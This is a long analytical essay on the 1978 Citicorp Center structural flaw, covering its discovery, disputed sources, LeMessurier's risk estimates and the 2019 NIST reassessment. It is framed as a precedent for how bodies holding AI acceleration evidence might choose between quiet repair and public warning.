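# The 1978 Citicorp Center Flaw: Quiet Repair, Public Warning and the Lessons for Holders of AI Acceleration Evidence

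## The tower, the people and the summer of 1978

Citicorp Center, a 59-story office tower in New York City, opened in October 1977. In the summer of 1978, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a strong wind from the wrong direction could knock it down. Crews strengthened the steel frame at night for about two months while office workers kept using the building by day. Citicorp, the bank that owned the tower, told the public that there was no danger, and the real reason for the work was not published until 1995. Engineering schools have taught the case ever since, mostly as a model of professional honesty. Critics have attacked the secrecy, and more recent research has raised doubts about whether the tower was in danger at all.

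LeMessurier and the bank chose a quiet repair, in which the few parties able to fix a danger do so without telling the people exposed to it. The alternative was a public warning, which would have told those people in time for them to act. The question of when a quiet repair is right now arises for AI as well. Developers can measure how much AI systems are speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. They may share this AI acceleration evidence with an intermediary, an outside body that receives their sensitive data under a promise of confidentiality. If the evidence looks alarming, the intermediary has to choose between working quietly with the developers and warning governments or the public. The tower is a precedent of sorts, but how much of one depends on what happened in 1978 and how well those events are known.

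### The building

The tower has an odd shape because it had to fit over a church. In the early 1970s Citicorp wanted a whole block on the east side of Lexington Avenue, between 53rd and 54th Streets, but St. Peter's Lutheran Church owned the northwest corner. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the *New Yorker* article that broke the story, the church agreed to let the bank demolish its decaying Gothic building if the bank built a new, free-standing church on the same corner, beneath the tower.

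That ruled out a column at the northwest corner. LeMessurier instead stood the tower on four columns, one at the middle of each side, an arrangement he first sketched on a napkin in a Greek restaurant. The columns are 114 feet high and the whole tower is 915, according to the industry magazine Modern Steel Construction (2012). The corners overhang by 72 feet, one above the church and another above a plaza.

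Chevron braces, steel diagonals that form large V's behind the tower's aluminum skin, carry weight and wind force from those hanging corners to the middle of each side. There are 48 diagonals in six tiers of eight, with one V on each face in each tier. Each V stands eight stories high with its point at the middle of the face, so the load that a tier collects at the corners runs down the two arms and into the line of the column. LeMessurier wanted to show the braces on the outside, but the architect refused. The refusal was lucky, because welders could later reach the joints from inside the building.

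Kremer's critical 2002 essay, *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, adds that each diagonal had five joints. The construction drawings called for welds there. Bethlehem Steel, which made and erected the frame, offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit if the joints could be bolted instead, and LeMessurier's New York office accepted on August 1, 1974. Bolts were weaker than welds but strong enough for the wind forces the engineers had calculated.

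The frame was also light, with 25,000 tons of steel compared with 60,000 in the Empire State Building, and a light tower sways more. To keep tenants from feeling ill, LeMessurier had a tuned mass damper installed near the top. It was a concrete block of about 400 tons that floated on a film of oil and was connected to the frame by springs. When the tower swayed, the block's inertia countered the movement. No large building had used such a damper before. Its designers meant it for comfort, not safety, and it needed electric power, which a big storm might well cut off.

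### The people

LeMessurier (he pronounced it "LeMeasure") was 52 and near the top of his profession. The National Academy of Engineering had elected him earlier that year, and he taught a structures class to architecture students at Harvard. His main office was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Robert McNamara was the managing principal for the Citicorp job. Stanley Goldstein ran the New York office, which was a joint venture with an older Manhattan firm and produced the construction drawings. Both men's later recollections differed from LeMessurier's on important points.

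Hugh Stubbins, the architect, held the main contract with Citicorp, and his firm was upstairs from LeMessurier's in Cambridge. Alan Davenport directed the wind tunnel laboratory at the University of Western Ontario and was a world authority on how buildings behave in high winds. His laboratory had tested scale models of the tower during its design, so Davenport had the data LeMessurier needed when he began to worry.

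Lawyers for LeMessurier's liability insurer called in Leslie Robertson, who had been a structural consultant for the World Trade Center and had studied the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes and floods. He went on to advise Citicorp. Morgenstern describes Robertson and LeMessurier as peers but not friends, and Robertson was the more pessimistic from the start.

Walter Wriston, Citicorp's chairman and one of the most influential bankers in the country, was responsible for the bank's decision. John Reed, an executive vice-president, was the first executive at the bank to hear the news. He had an engineering background, had been involved in the tower's design and construction, and later succeeded Wriston. Two vice-presidents, Henry DeFord and Robert Dexter, managed the repair.

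### Chronology

Morgenstern's article supplies nearly all the dates.

- May 1978: At a meeting about two new towers in Pittsburgh, LeMessurier learns, by his own account for the first time, that bolts and not welds join the Citicorp braces.
- June: A student from New Jersey telephones him about the position of the columns. Afterwards, with a Harvard lecture in mind, he calculates the effect of a quartering wind, which strikes a building's corner and so pushes on two sides at once.
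- July 24: He flies to New York and finds that his office there considered only face winds, which strike one side squarely, when it approved the bolts.
- July 26: In London, Ontario, Davenport and his deputy tell him that the stresses could be higher than he has calculated.
- July 28: At his summer house on a lake island in Maine, he works through the wind tunnel figures joint by joint. He concludes that a sixteen-year storm, one with a one-in-sixteen chance of occurring in any given year, could bring the tower down if the damper lost power.
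- July 31: He tells Stubbins's lawyer, Carl Sapers, over lunch and then calls his insurer.
- August 1: He explains the problem to the insurer's lawyers and to Robertson, and that evening to Stubbins.
- August 2: LeMessurier and Stubbins tell Reed. Later in the day Wriston comes to LeMessurier's New York office and backs the repair.
- August 8: Citicorp's main subsidiary, Citibank, puts out a reassuring press release. In the afternoon LeMessurier tells ten city officials what is really wrong.
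- August 9: A strike shuts the city's major newspapers. Welders start work at about this time.
- September 1: Hurricane Ella is off Cape Hatteras and seems to be heading for New York, and the group that holds a secret evacuation plan meets at 6:30 a.m. Within hours the storm turns out to sea.
- September 13: The weather watch ends. On the same day Citicorp notifies LeMessurier and Stubbins that it will seek to recover its costs.
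- October: The welders finish.
- May 29, 1995: *The New Yorker* publishes Morgenstern's article.

LeMessurier reached the chairman of the bank five days after his calculation in Maine, but the public did not learn of the flaw for more than sixteen years. It might have taken longer if Morgenstern had not heard about the crisis in conversation at a dinner party, as Kremer reports.

### Two students

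LeMessurier always said that a student's call set him thinking. He never learned the caller's name, but two people are now known to have asked him or his firm about the tower in 1978.

Diane Hartley was a senior at Princeton, writing a thesis on the tower under the engineer David Billington. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier*, a teaching case with an addendum on Hartley by the ethicist Caroline Whitbeck, describes her dealings with the firm. The firm put her in touch with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office, who sent her plans and many of his calculations. She thought it odd that no second engineer had initialed them, which was the usual check. When she calculated the stresses herself, she found that quartering winds produced significantly higher stresses than face winds. Holland's CNN article *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*,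 for which Hartley gave an interview in 2025, puts the increase at 42 percent. She asked Weinstein for his own quartering-wind figures, and he said he would send them, but she never received them. He also assured her that the building was safe and its design "more efficient". Hartley was 21, her thesis was late, and she assumed that the mistake was hers. She quoted Weinstein's assurance in the thesis, which also contained the numbers that contradicted it. Billington noticed the inconsistency and queried it in his comments, but neither he nor Hartley thought they had found an emergency.

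Lee DeCarolis was a freshman architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis (2022) recalls that he had to write a paper on an unusual structure for an introductory class, and that his professor, named Zoldos, had reservations about a tower with columns in the middle of its sides. DeCarolis called the architect's office, which referred him to LeMessurier. LeMessurier talked for a few minutes, left for a meeting and, to DeCarolis's amazement, called back half an hour later. They discussed the columns and the damper. DeCarolis knew nothing about quartering winds or bolts and did not suggest that anything was wrong with the building. He learned what had followed only in 2011, four years after LeMessurier's death, when a colleague lent him a book of curious stories about technology and he recognized himself in one of them.

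For a long time, Hartley was accepted as the mystery student. She first heard of the student in a 1990s television documentary and assumed it was a better researcher. In 2003 Billington told her that it was most likely her. He and Hartley explained his reasoning in *Structural Integrity*, an episode of the radio program 99% Invisible. He knew the heads of New Jersey's few engineering programs, and none of them knew of another student working on the tower. But such a survey could easily miss an architecture freshman writing a paper for an introductory class.

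DeCarolis fits LeMessurier's description much better. In a 1995 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), LeMessurier remembered a male student from New Jersey, probably in architecture, whose teacher had assigned him the building to study. The interrupted conversation and the return call also appear in Morgenstern's article. The match is slightly weaker evidence because DeCarolis recognized himself in a published version of the story 33 years after the event and may have absorbed some of its details, but he was still very probably the caller.

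The matter stays unsettled because the student who called did not necessarily find the flaw. In Morgenstern's version, LeMessurier brought up quartering winds on the telephone as a point in the design's favor, and only later ran the numbers to entertain his class. "The student didn't alarm me at all," he told Karagianis in *The Right Stuff*, an interview for an MIT magazine. Hartley did have the right worry, but she never spoke to LeMessurier. If her question reached him, it went through Weinstein, who told 99% Invisible that he had no memory of it either way but would have passed such a message on. LeMessurier also supposedly said that he had never talked to the student. Whitbeck got this from Hartley, who had it from someone else, and it contradicts what LeMessurier told an audience at MIT.

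Many retellings merge the two students into one prescient caller. The narration on 99% Invisible has the student asking LeMessurier about quartering winds. Marani's (2025) review, *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, has both students asking whether the bracing could withstand diagonal winds, but DeCarolis flatly denies having asked this. The book under review, *The Great Miscalculation* (2025) by the attorney Michael Greenburg, is more careful. Greenburg grants that neither student claims sole credit but has "little doubt" that each of them profoundly affected what came next. Even that seems too strong in Hartley's case, since nobody has traced her question past Weinstein. Her account does establish that someone outside the firm had a figure close to LeMessurier's 40 percent, apparently before he did, and dropped the matter because an engineer at the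 firm told her the building was fine.

### How good the sources are

Most of what we know about the discovery comes from LeMessurier. Morgenstern telephoned him in late 1991. After several weeks of checking Morgenstern's references and reading samples of his work, LeMessurier took him to the house in Maine and told him the story over a long weekend. Morgenstern also had "Project SERENE", LeMessurier's confidential thirty-page account of the errors. Morgenstern interviewed other people too, including Robertson, the construction manager Arthur Nusbaum and Mike Reilly of the Red Cross, and parts of the story after the bank knew come from their memories.

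Greenburg's book is the fullest account so far, but it still depends partly on LeMessurier. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record, lists his sources: the Project SERENE file, which he found among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard, Morgenstern's interview notes, and new interviews with LeMessurier's relatives and associates. The first two trace back to LeMessurier. The new interviews add fresh material, and in several of them people question his judgment. The reviewer found LeMessurier's confession somewhat less admirable after reading the book, but still admirable.

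Two of LeMessurier's senior colleagues dispute his version of how the error arose. LeMessurier said he learned about the bolts only in May 1978, years after his New York office had approved them. McNamara told Kremer that he had taken the proposal to LeMessurier, that they had done calculations on it together, and that the Cambridge office had approved the idea before New York approved the details. Karagianis's article supports both accounts. Karagianis writes that LeMessurier "okayed the change" but, a paragraph later, dates the student's call to a month after LeMessurier learned of the change.

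Accounts also differ on quartering winds. LeMessurier said he did not examine them until the tower was occupied, but McNamara said he studied them at the outset and decided that they did not govern the design. Goldstein recalled that engineers of tall buildings always consider quartering winds, and that this bracing looked so simple that it seemed obvious it could take them. Morgenstern's article contains a hint in McNamara and Goldstein's favor. It describes a telephone call in June in which LeMessurier explained that mid-side columns were the strongest arrangement against quartering winds, an idea he must have got from somewhere other than his new calculations, which he had not yet begun.

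None of these witnesses is neutral. McNamara and Goldstein had been in charge of the work and had their own reputations to protect, and they gave Kremer their versions more than twenty years after the repair. LeMessurier had been ready to argue, if Citicorp sued him for negligence, that calculating quartering winds would have been unusual. That argument would have been harder to make if he had considered those winds and misjudged them. The dispute about the bolts is one man's word against another's, but the colleagues' account of the winds seems more likely.

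These disputes are mainly about blame for the original mistake. They matter less for the choice between quiet repair and public warning, because other people witnessed events from July 31 onward, and newspapers in August 1978 printed what the bank and the city said. The size of the danger is harder to confirm. Davenport's laboratory supplied the forces on each part of the frame, but LeMessurier worked out on his own, over a few days in Maine, what those forces meant for the building and how often a storm strong enough to bring it down would come. Robertson's office later wrote to Engineering News-Record implying that the problems were worse than LeMessurier had admitted.

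## How dangerous the engineers believed the building was

LeMessurier estimated the chance of collapse at one in sixteen a year, a figure that nearly every account of the case repeats. He calculated the wind's force on the braces, then the resulting force on their bolts, and used New York's weather records to estimate how often a wind strong enough to cause collapse would occur. Anyone can check most of these steps with school arithmetic, but some are more reliable than others.

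### What a diagonal wind did to the braces

Engineers can treat a diagonal wind as two face winds blowing at once. A northwest wind that pushes on a tower with a force of 1 pushes it south with a force of about 0.71 (1 divided by the square root of two) and east with the same force. In an ordinary braced tower with columns at the corners, the braces on each face resist only the push along that face, so the most heavily loaded braces carry less in a diagonal wind (0.71) than in a face wind (1).

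Citicorp Center had no columns under its corners. Two braces met at each corner, one from each adjoining face, and with nothing below to hold the corner in place they had to balance each other. If the wind made one brace push the corner up, the other had to pull it down equally hard. A north wind therefore loaded all eight braces in a tier, stretching four and squeezing four. A west wind did the same in a different pattern. Adding the two patterns, with tension as plus and compression as minus, gives the forces in a northwest wind:

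| Brace | Southward push | Eastward push | Northwest wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| North face, east arm | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| North face, west arm | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| West face, south arm | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| West face, north arm | −0.71 | +0.71 | 0 |
| South face, west arm | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| South face, east arm | −0.71 | +0.71 | 0 |
| East face, north arm | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
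| East face, south arm | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

In half the braces the two pushes cancel, and in the other half they add up to 1.41 times the force that an equally strong face wind would produce. LeMessurier called this "very peculiar behavior". The dangerous braces were the two in each tier that carried this larger force in tension (+1.41), because tension pulls a joint apart while compression presses it together.

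The same arithmetic explains why he could assure a student in June that mid-side columns were the best defense against quartering winds. He was right about the columns, because each opposite pair resists only one of a diagonal wind's two pushes and so takes 0.71 of the force it would take from a face wind. But the diagonal wind increased the force in the braces.

The flaw was easy to miss with the methods of the time. Computers could analyze frames in the 1970s, but they were slow and expensive. In *The Secret Race to Save a New York Skyscraper From Collapse*, a video by the construction channel The B1M, the structural engineer Donald Friedman explains that the designers ran two separate two-dimensional analyses, one for north-south wind and one for east-west wind. Neither analysis included both winds, so neither could reveal a brace in which their forces added together.

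Hartley's 42 percent increase is a factor of 1.42, so close to the square root of two that she probably split the wind into components the same way LeMessurier did. Her agreement with him is a good check on his arithmetic but much weaker evidence about real storms, because anyone who makes the same assumptions about this frame will get the same answer.

In some accounts, the stress doubles instead of rising by 40 percent. Penn State's *Citicorp Center*, a case study that draws on a lecture LeMessurier gave at MIT in 1995, gives both figures. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh traces the doubling to a sketch from that lecture. In the sketch, a corner wind seems to load each of two faces about as heavily as a face wind would load one, so the loads add up to 2 times that of a face wind instead of 1.41 times. Both versions treat the two loads as steady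 and perfectly synchronized, which real gusts are not, and modern wind studies cast doubt on whether corner winds were the worst case. LeMessurier's reasoning about the bolts started from the 40 percent figure.

### Why 40 percent became 160

The tower's weight pressed its joints together, so the bolts had to hold only the part of the wind's pull that exceeded that pressure. Suppose a face wind pulls on a joint with 100 units of force and the weight presses it together with 75. The bolts then hold 25. A diagonal wind raises the pull to 140, but the weight still presses with 75, so the bolts hold 65, which is 160 percent more than before.

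The size of the increase depends on how nearly the two forces cancel. With a squeeze of 50 instead of 75, the load would rise from 50 to 90, or only 80 percent. The reported 160 percent implies that the weight offset about three quarters of the pull from a face wind. Davenport's laboratory told LeMessurier that the 40 percent figure was right in theory, but that a storm could set the whole frame shaking and push the stress higher. Penn State gives 60 percent as a possible increase. In the example, that would raise the pull to 160 and the load on the bolts to 85, more than three times the original 25.

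This also explains why the tower showed no signs of trouble. "There's no cracks; the building behaves itself perfectly," LeMessurier said in a lecture that Holland quotes. In the example, the joints stay in compression until the pull of a diagonal wind exceeds the squeeze of 75, which takes more than half the wind's full force. Above that point, the load on the bolts climbs steeply. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a diagonal wind 10 percent faster would pull with 169 units instead of 140 and raise the load on the bolts from 65 to 94, or by 45 percent. A small error in the estimated wind speed could therefore make the predicted danger much too high or much too low.

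### Too few bolts

The extra force would not have mattered much if the joints had been welded. A full-penetration weld makes two pieces of steel about as strong as one, and the braces were strong enough for the extra force. In a bolted joint, engineers choose the number of bolts to suit a calculated load. Bethlehem Steel designed its bolts for the loads that LeMessurier's firm supplied, which accounted only for winds blowing straight at the building's faces.

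On July 24, LeMessurier found that his New York office had made another mistake. The American Institute of Steel Construction's specification for steel frames let engineers subtract only three quarters of the weight's pressure from the wind's pull when designing column joints that wind might pull apart. Leaving out the other quarter provided a sensible margin of safety, because the load on a joint can grow quickly. The office had classed the diagonal braces as parts of a truss, to which the rule did not apply, and subtracted all of the pressure.

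*LeMessurier Stands Tall* (Vardaro 2016), a case study by a lawyer for the architects' organization AIA Trust, gives a worked example for one joint. Each bolt can carry 100 kips (a kip is a force of 1,000 pounds). The first two rows below are Vardaro's, and the last two apply the 40 percent increase to the same numbers.

| Wind | Share of weight subtracted | Load on the joint | Bolts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
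| Face | All | 2,000 − 1,600 = 400 kips | 4 |
| Face | Three quarters | 2,000 − 1,200 = 800 kips | 8 |
| Diagonal | All | 2,800 − 1,600 = 1,200 kips | 12 |
| Diagonal | Three quarters | 2,800 − 1,200 = 1,600 kips | 16 |

The joints had four bolts. According to Holland, LeMessurier determined that they should have had fourteen. The last row of the example gives sixteen, probably because the inputs are round numbers. Those inputs also make the rise from a face wind to a diagonal wind 200 percent rather than 160, because the weight in the example offsets four fifths of the pull.

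In this example, how the braces were classed mattered nearly as much as the wind. The actual pull on the joint in a diagonal wind, after subtracting the full weight resting on it, is 1,200 kips. Eight bolts would have carried one and a half times their rated load and might have held, because engineers normally rate bolts well below the load that breaks them. Four bolts had to carry three times their rated load.

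### Whose mistake it was

LeMessurier said his New York office had approved the bolts without telling him. But according to ENR, Greenburg's book cites a member of the New York firm in the joint venture, who said LeMessurier's firm was responsible for both the basic design and the switch to bolts.

Even if LeMessurier knew of the change, as McNamara says, he may not have understood that it was dangerous. McNamara told Kremer that he and LeMessurier had calculated how the stretching of the bolts would affect the tower's movement. They could have done that correctly without noticing that the bolts were too weak for a diagonal wind. Penn State argues that it makes no difference whether LeMessurier knew, because the bolts suited the loads that his own firm had supplied, and those loads were wrong. That seems right about responsibility for the error, but whether he told the truth about it afterwards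 is a separate question.

The dispute about whether anyone had studied diagonal winds depends partly on what engineers were expected to do. LeMessurier could point to the city's building code, which in the early 1970s mentioned only winds at right angles to a building's faces. But Kremer found that the code in force until late 1968 had required frames to resist wind "from any direction", and that the designers of many other tall buildings had considered diagonal winds. The engineer Matthys Levy told Kremer that the requirement was implicit even when the code did not state it. The tower's novel frame also warranted more than the minimum checks.

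Holland, whose article is based on Greenburg's book, writes that LeMessurier claimed to have considered diagonal wind. That claim contradicts LeMessurier's usual story and fits McNamara's. If it is true, LeMessurier got the wrong answer in the early 1970s rather than overlooking the question.

### The weakest joint

The frame had 48 braces with five joints in each, or about 240 joints. LeMessurier went through them in Maine and concluded that the weakest was at the thirtieth floor and that its failure would bring down the whole tower. Penn State and PBS's *Citicorp Headquarters* put the weakest point on the thirteenth floor. Penn State's main source was a recorded lecture, in which "thirtieth" would be easy to mishear as "thirteenth". The thirtieth is better supported, since Morgenstern had LeMessurier's written account and remarks on the coincidence that the first repair meeting took place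 on that floor.

In many frames, when one part breaks, its neighbors can take over some of the load. Greenburg told Holland that this tower had "no redundancy", so the failure of a single connection would lead to total collapse. LeMessurier wrote that the collapse would have come suddenly and without warning.

LeMessurier calculated a one-in-sixteen chance of a storm strong enough to tear apart the joint at the thirtieth floor. That is the same as the chance of collapse only if one torn joint is enough to bring down the building. Assuming so is prudent when thousands of lives are at stake, and the lack of other routes for the load makes it plausible. But if the frame could have survived one broken joint for the length of a gust, the true risk of collapse was lower than one in sixteen.

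### One in sixteen, or one in fifty-five

The wind tunnel figures covered the frame with the tuned mass damper running and with it off. LeMessurier calculated how strong a storm would have to be to break the weakest joint, then used New York weather records to find how often such storms came. The average was once in sixteen years with the damper off, or 6.25 percent in any one year, and once in fifty-five years with it running, or about 1.8 percent. Morgenstern reports that after the repair the tower could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper, which means a risk of about 0.14 percent a year, less than one-fortieth of the original risk with the damper off.

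Sources report these numbers differently. Holland and *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), the American Society of Civil Engineers' review of Greenburg's book, both give fifty years instead of fifty-five for the tower with its damper, a difference too small to matter. PBS gives a one-in-sixteen chance of collapse "during hurricane season", but LeMessurier's figure was for a whole year. Penn State misreads the fifty-five-year figure as the storm the engineers had designed the tower for, when it was LeMessurier's result for the flawed building, assuming the damper worked.

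When the insurer's lawyers asked LeMessurier on August 1 whether it would take winds of 80, 90 or 95 miles an hour to knock the building down, he answered that speed alone meant little, because direction and duration mattered too. Vardaro still gives a speed of 70 miles an hour, a little below hurricane force. That figure makes the danger easy to picture, but it cannot be compared with other wind records without the height at which the wind was measured and the length of the gust.

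### Why Robertson would not count the damper

The engineers' main technical disagreement at that first meeting with the lawyers was over the gap between one in sixteen and one in fifty-five. LeMessurier thought people could stay in the tower in all but the most violent weather, because the damper would steady it and emergency generators would keep the damper running. Robertson agreed that it was important to keep the damper running, but he refused to treat it as a reason to worry less.

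He objected that nobody had shown that the damper worked as a safety device. It had run without a fault, but only since earlier that year, so it had not yet been through a full hurricane season. It was also complicated. According to Penn State, when sensors detected movement, a 50-horsepower pump came on, and about four minutes later the block was floating on oil and free to move. Friedman told The B1M that engineers generally do not count on a damper to keep a building standing.

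The power supply was another weakness. The city had suffered a 25-hour blackout only a year earlier, in July 1977. LeMessurier's office arranged for backup generators within hours of Wriston's visit on August 2, but Robertson was not reassured by generators in general. Shortly after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, he noted that the emergency generators there "lasted for fifteen minutes".

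According to LeMessurier's figures, a storm beyond the fifty-five-year level would bring down the tower even if the damper worked. A storm between the sixteen-year and fifty-five-year levels would do so only if the damper failed. If the damper had an even chance of failing, the annual risk of collapse was about 4 percent. If the generators cut the damper's chance of failure to one in ten, the annual risk was about 2.3 percent.

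LeMessurier had some grounds for confidence, since the wind tunnel data let him estimate how much the damper would help. But nobody had seen how such a damper would perform in a severe storm, and a wrong guess could kill thousands of people. Robertson was right to plan around the sixteen-year figure, even though the true risk with generators in place was probably closer to LeMessurier's estimate.

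Robertson also doubted that the braces were the only problem. The one-in-sixteen figure covered only one way the tower could fail, and he insisted on a re-examination of the entire structure. According to Morgenstern, he suspected that trenches for electrical connections had weakened the floors, but tests showed that the floors were sound. He also thought the columns might be very slightly out of plumb, and had extra bracing added above the fourteenth floor as a precaution. The re-examination does not seem to have uncovered anything as serious as the bolts. At the first meeting, before he could check anything, Robertson had told the lawyers that the problem was very serious "if this is in fact the case".

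### The risk over six weeks

The interim risk, the chance of a collapse between the discovery of the danger and the end of the repair, can be estimated from the annual figure. The bank learned of the flaw on August 2, and the weather watch ended 42 days later, on September 13. If dangerous storms were equally likely on every day of the year and nobody had repaired anything, the chance of collapse in that time was 1 − (15/16)^(42/365), or about 0.7 percent (one in 135). With the damper working, the same formula with 54/55 gives about 0.2 percent (one in 475).

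But the likelihood of a storm varies through the year. August and September are the height of the hurricane season, which is why Kremer stresses that the secrecy coincided with the time of greatest threat. If all of the year's dangerous storms fell in August, September and October, the risk over the 42 days would be about 2.9 percent without the damper and 0.8 percent with it. These figures overstate the seasonal effect, because New York also gets violent winds in winter and spring.

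The repairs, however, lowered the risk. LeMessurier had the welders start with the most critical joints and charted how much each finished joint reduced the risk. They had finished the worst joints by the time Hurricane Ella approached. If the risk stayed at its full level until welding began on about August 9 and then fell steadily to almost nothing by September 13, the totals drop by roughly 40 percent, from 2.9 percent to 1.7 percent and from 0.7 percent to 0.4 percent.

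Based on LeMessurier's figures, a fair estimate of the interim risk is about 1 percent without the damper and about 0.3 percent with it. People who worked in and around the tower ran that risk without knowing it. The quiet repair was always likely to end without a disaster, so the fact that it did is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking. The risk was also far higher than people would normally accept from an office building. Even 0.3 percent is about the risk the repaired tower would pose over two years.

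### Certain collapse by 2000

LeMessurier later described the danger as greater than his own numbers implied. In an analysis that Holland quotes, he put the probability of total collapse before the century ended at "100%". At one chance in sixteen a year without the damper, the probability of at least one storm strong enough to topple the tower in the 22 years from 1978 to 2000 is 1 − (15/16)^22, or about 76 percent. With the damper working throughout, it is about 33 percent. Without the damper or repairs, the probability would take 71 years to reach 99 percent.

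The repairs were urgent in 1978 because the chance of a sixteen-year storm was one in sixteen "in any year, including that one", as LeMessurier told Morgenstern. People often take the term to mean a storm that arrives every sixteen years, and LeMessurier encouraged that reading when he spoke in the same interviews of "sixteen years to failure". If the tower had had sixteen years left, the bank could have emptied it and repaired it without hurry.

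## Whether the danger was real

All of LeMessurier's odds depend on the assumption that a diagonal wind was the worst the tower could face. In 2019, four engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, tested that assumption on a computer model of a very similar building and found that wind blowing straight at a face was worse. If their result holds for the real tower, the danger that prompted two months of welding may not have existed.

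### The NIST study

The results surprised the engineers, who spent a good deal of time making sure of them. One of the four, Dat Duthinh, had studied under Billington, Hartley's thesis supervisor. Duthinh explains in *Blown Away*, a post on NIST's blog, that his group wanted to draw attention to its new method of calculating wind loads, called database-assisted design, and picked Citicorp Center because it was famous. He writes in a 2019 article for Engineers Ireland that they also hoped to find out how narrowly New York had escaped a catastrophe.

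The tower's own wind tunnel tests were still confidential, so *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) used published measurements from Tokyo Polytechnic University. Researchers there had placed a square model, five times as tall as it was wide, in a wind tunnel and recorded the pressure at 500 points on its walls, 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. The paper used the upper 400 points, which matched the part of the tower between its legs and its slanted crown. Events happen faster on a small model, so the 30 seconds represent about an hour of storm. This assumes a scale of 1 to 478, with a wind of 11 meters a second in the tunnel standing for 44.6 meters a second (100 miles an hour) at the real roof.

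They then designed a steel frame 238 meters tall and 47.8 meters wide, with a central core, a leg at the middle of each side and six tiers of chevron braces. They chose trial sizes for the steel members and calculated how the frame would vibrate. For each instant of the recording, they converted the pressures into a force on each floor and added the forces from the building's swaying. They used these forces to calculate the load on twelve of the members, six of them braces, and divided each load by the most that member could carry. A result of 1 meant the member had reached its limit. They resized the members, repeated the analysis and compared winds on the four faces with winds on the four corners.

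In the 1970s, engineers could estimate the largest load in each direction, but they had to guess to what extent those loads occurred at the same time. The newer method avoids this guess by adding only forces that occur at the same moment.

The table gives the main results, with overturning moments in billions of newton-meters (GN·m). The overturning moment is force multiplied by height above the base, and it measures how strongly the wind tends to topple the building.

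| Measure | Face wind | Corner wind |
|---|---|---|
| Peak moment along the wind | 5.35 GN·m | 4.31 GN·m |
| Peak moment across the wind | 6.01 GN·m | 2.90 GN·m |
| Peak of the two combined | 6.58 GN·m | 4.35 GN·m |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg | 104 MN | 73.7 MN |
| Share of the braces' capacity in use | 72–82% | 53–61% |

LeMessurier had calculated that a corner wind would load the worst-affected braces 40 percent more than a face wind. But in the NIST model, a corner wind used about a quarter less of those braces' capacity than a face wind did.

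### Why a face wind could be worse

Wind hitting one face of a square tower also shakes it sideways, an effect LeMessurier's simple arithmetic left out. Swirls of air break away alternately from the left and right sides, each pulling the building toward that side. In the NIST model, this sideways rocking produced a larger moment than the push in the wind's direction. A corner wind caused much less rocking, and its push was about 20 percent weaker.

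The published moments give a rough guide to the forces in the braces. The worst-loaded braces carry the sum of the loads on the tower's north-south and east-west axes. A corner wind's moment of 4.31 splits into 3.05 on each axis, which adds up to 6.10 in those braces, so the addition that alarmed LeMessurier was real. But a face wind also loads both axes. Duthinh notes that the combined moment peaked at 6.58 when the sideways moment was at its own peak of 6.01, so the moment along the wind was then about 2.7. The sideways and along-wind moments add up to 8.7 in the worst-loaded braces. On this rough calculation, a corner wind loads those braces about 30 percent less than a face wind does, which is close to the difference Park and colleagues found.

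LeMessurier compared the corner wind with a face wind that pushed in only one direction. Even on that comparison, the NIST figures give an increase of 14 percent (6.10 against 5.35), not 40 percent, because the corner wind pushes less hard.

### How LeMessurier may have gone wrong

Duthinh had seen data from the original tests by the time he published a second article in June 2020. Davenport's laboratory had measured the moments about each axis for every ten degrees of wind direction and estimated each peak as the average plus 3.5 times the typical fluctuation. This method does not show when each peak occurred. The laboratory had the full recordings on magnetic tape, but the computers of the time could not use them to calculate how the force in each brace changed over time.

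Duthinh thinks LeMessurier filled the gap by adding the full peaks on both axes as if they occurred at the same time, which is how he got a doubled load in the sketch from his 1995 lecture.

Adding the two axes' peak loads exaggerates the total, but not by enough to explain the whole disagreement. Suppose the load on each axis averages 60 and swings between 20 and 100. Adding the two peaks gives 200. If the swings are independent, the averages add to 120 but the swings combine to only about 57 (40 times the square root of two). The realistic peak is then about 177, which adding the peaks overstates by 13 percent. Most of the gap between LeMessurier's result and NIST's must come from how hard a corner wind pushes on each axis and from the sideways rocking in a face wind.

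It is also unclear whether LeMessurier made this mistake. Duthinh himself finds it surprising, because LeMessurier consulted Davenport before deciding on the repair, and Davenport had published a method in 1964 for estimating the largest load from random gusts. According to Morgenstern, the laboratory calculated the forces on each member of the frame, and LeMessurier based the sixteen-year figure on them. He may have simplified the sketch for an audience seventeen years later. Duthinh bases his reconstruction on the lecture and the laboratory's practice in 1975, and does not check it against the 1978 calculations.

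### The neighbors and the modern rule

Park and colleagues modeled a building standing alone in open country, but the real one stands among other towers in midtown Manhattan. They acknowledge they could not tell how those towers would change the result. They also argue that measurement errors would affect face winds and corner winds equally. That is reasonable, but a neighboring tower can shelter one side of a building and leave another exposed, so its effect on the two winds could differ.

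The original tests partly answer this objection. Davenport's model included the buildings within 2,000 feet, and LeMessurier told his MIT audience that face winds had produced higher overturning moments than corner winds. DeCarolis, the student who telephoned him in 1978, thinks this agrees with NIST. In *Citicorp Building* he writes that he may have drawn attention to "a non-existing problem". Duthinh goes further and says the designers should have known from these measurements that face winds governed.

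But the total moment is a poor measure of the load on the braces. In the most heavily loaded braces, a corner wind produces 1.41 times the load expected from its total moment. A corner wind with a smaller total moment than a face wind can still load these braces more heavily, depending on how much the face wind rocks the tower sideways. Duthinh also reports that, in the laboratory's data, winds from the north, west and northwest produced moments of comparable range on each axis. In the NIST model, by contrast, a corner wind could produce a moment of no more than 4.35 on either axis, against 6.01 for a face wind. Corner winds may therefore have been a bigger problem for the real tower than for the isolated model.

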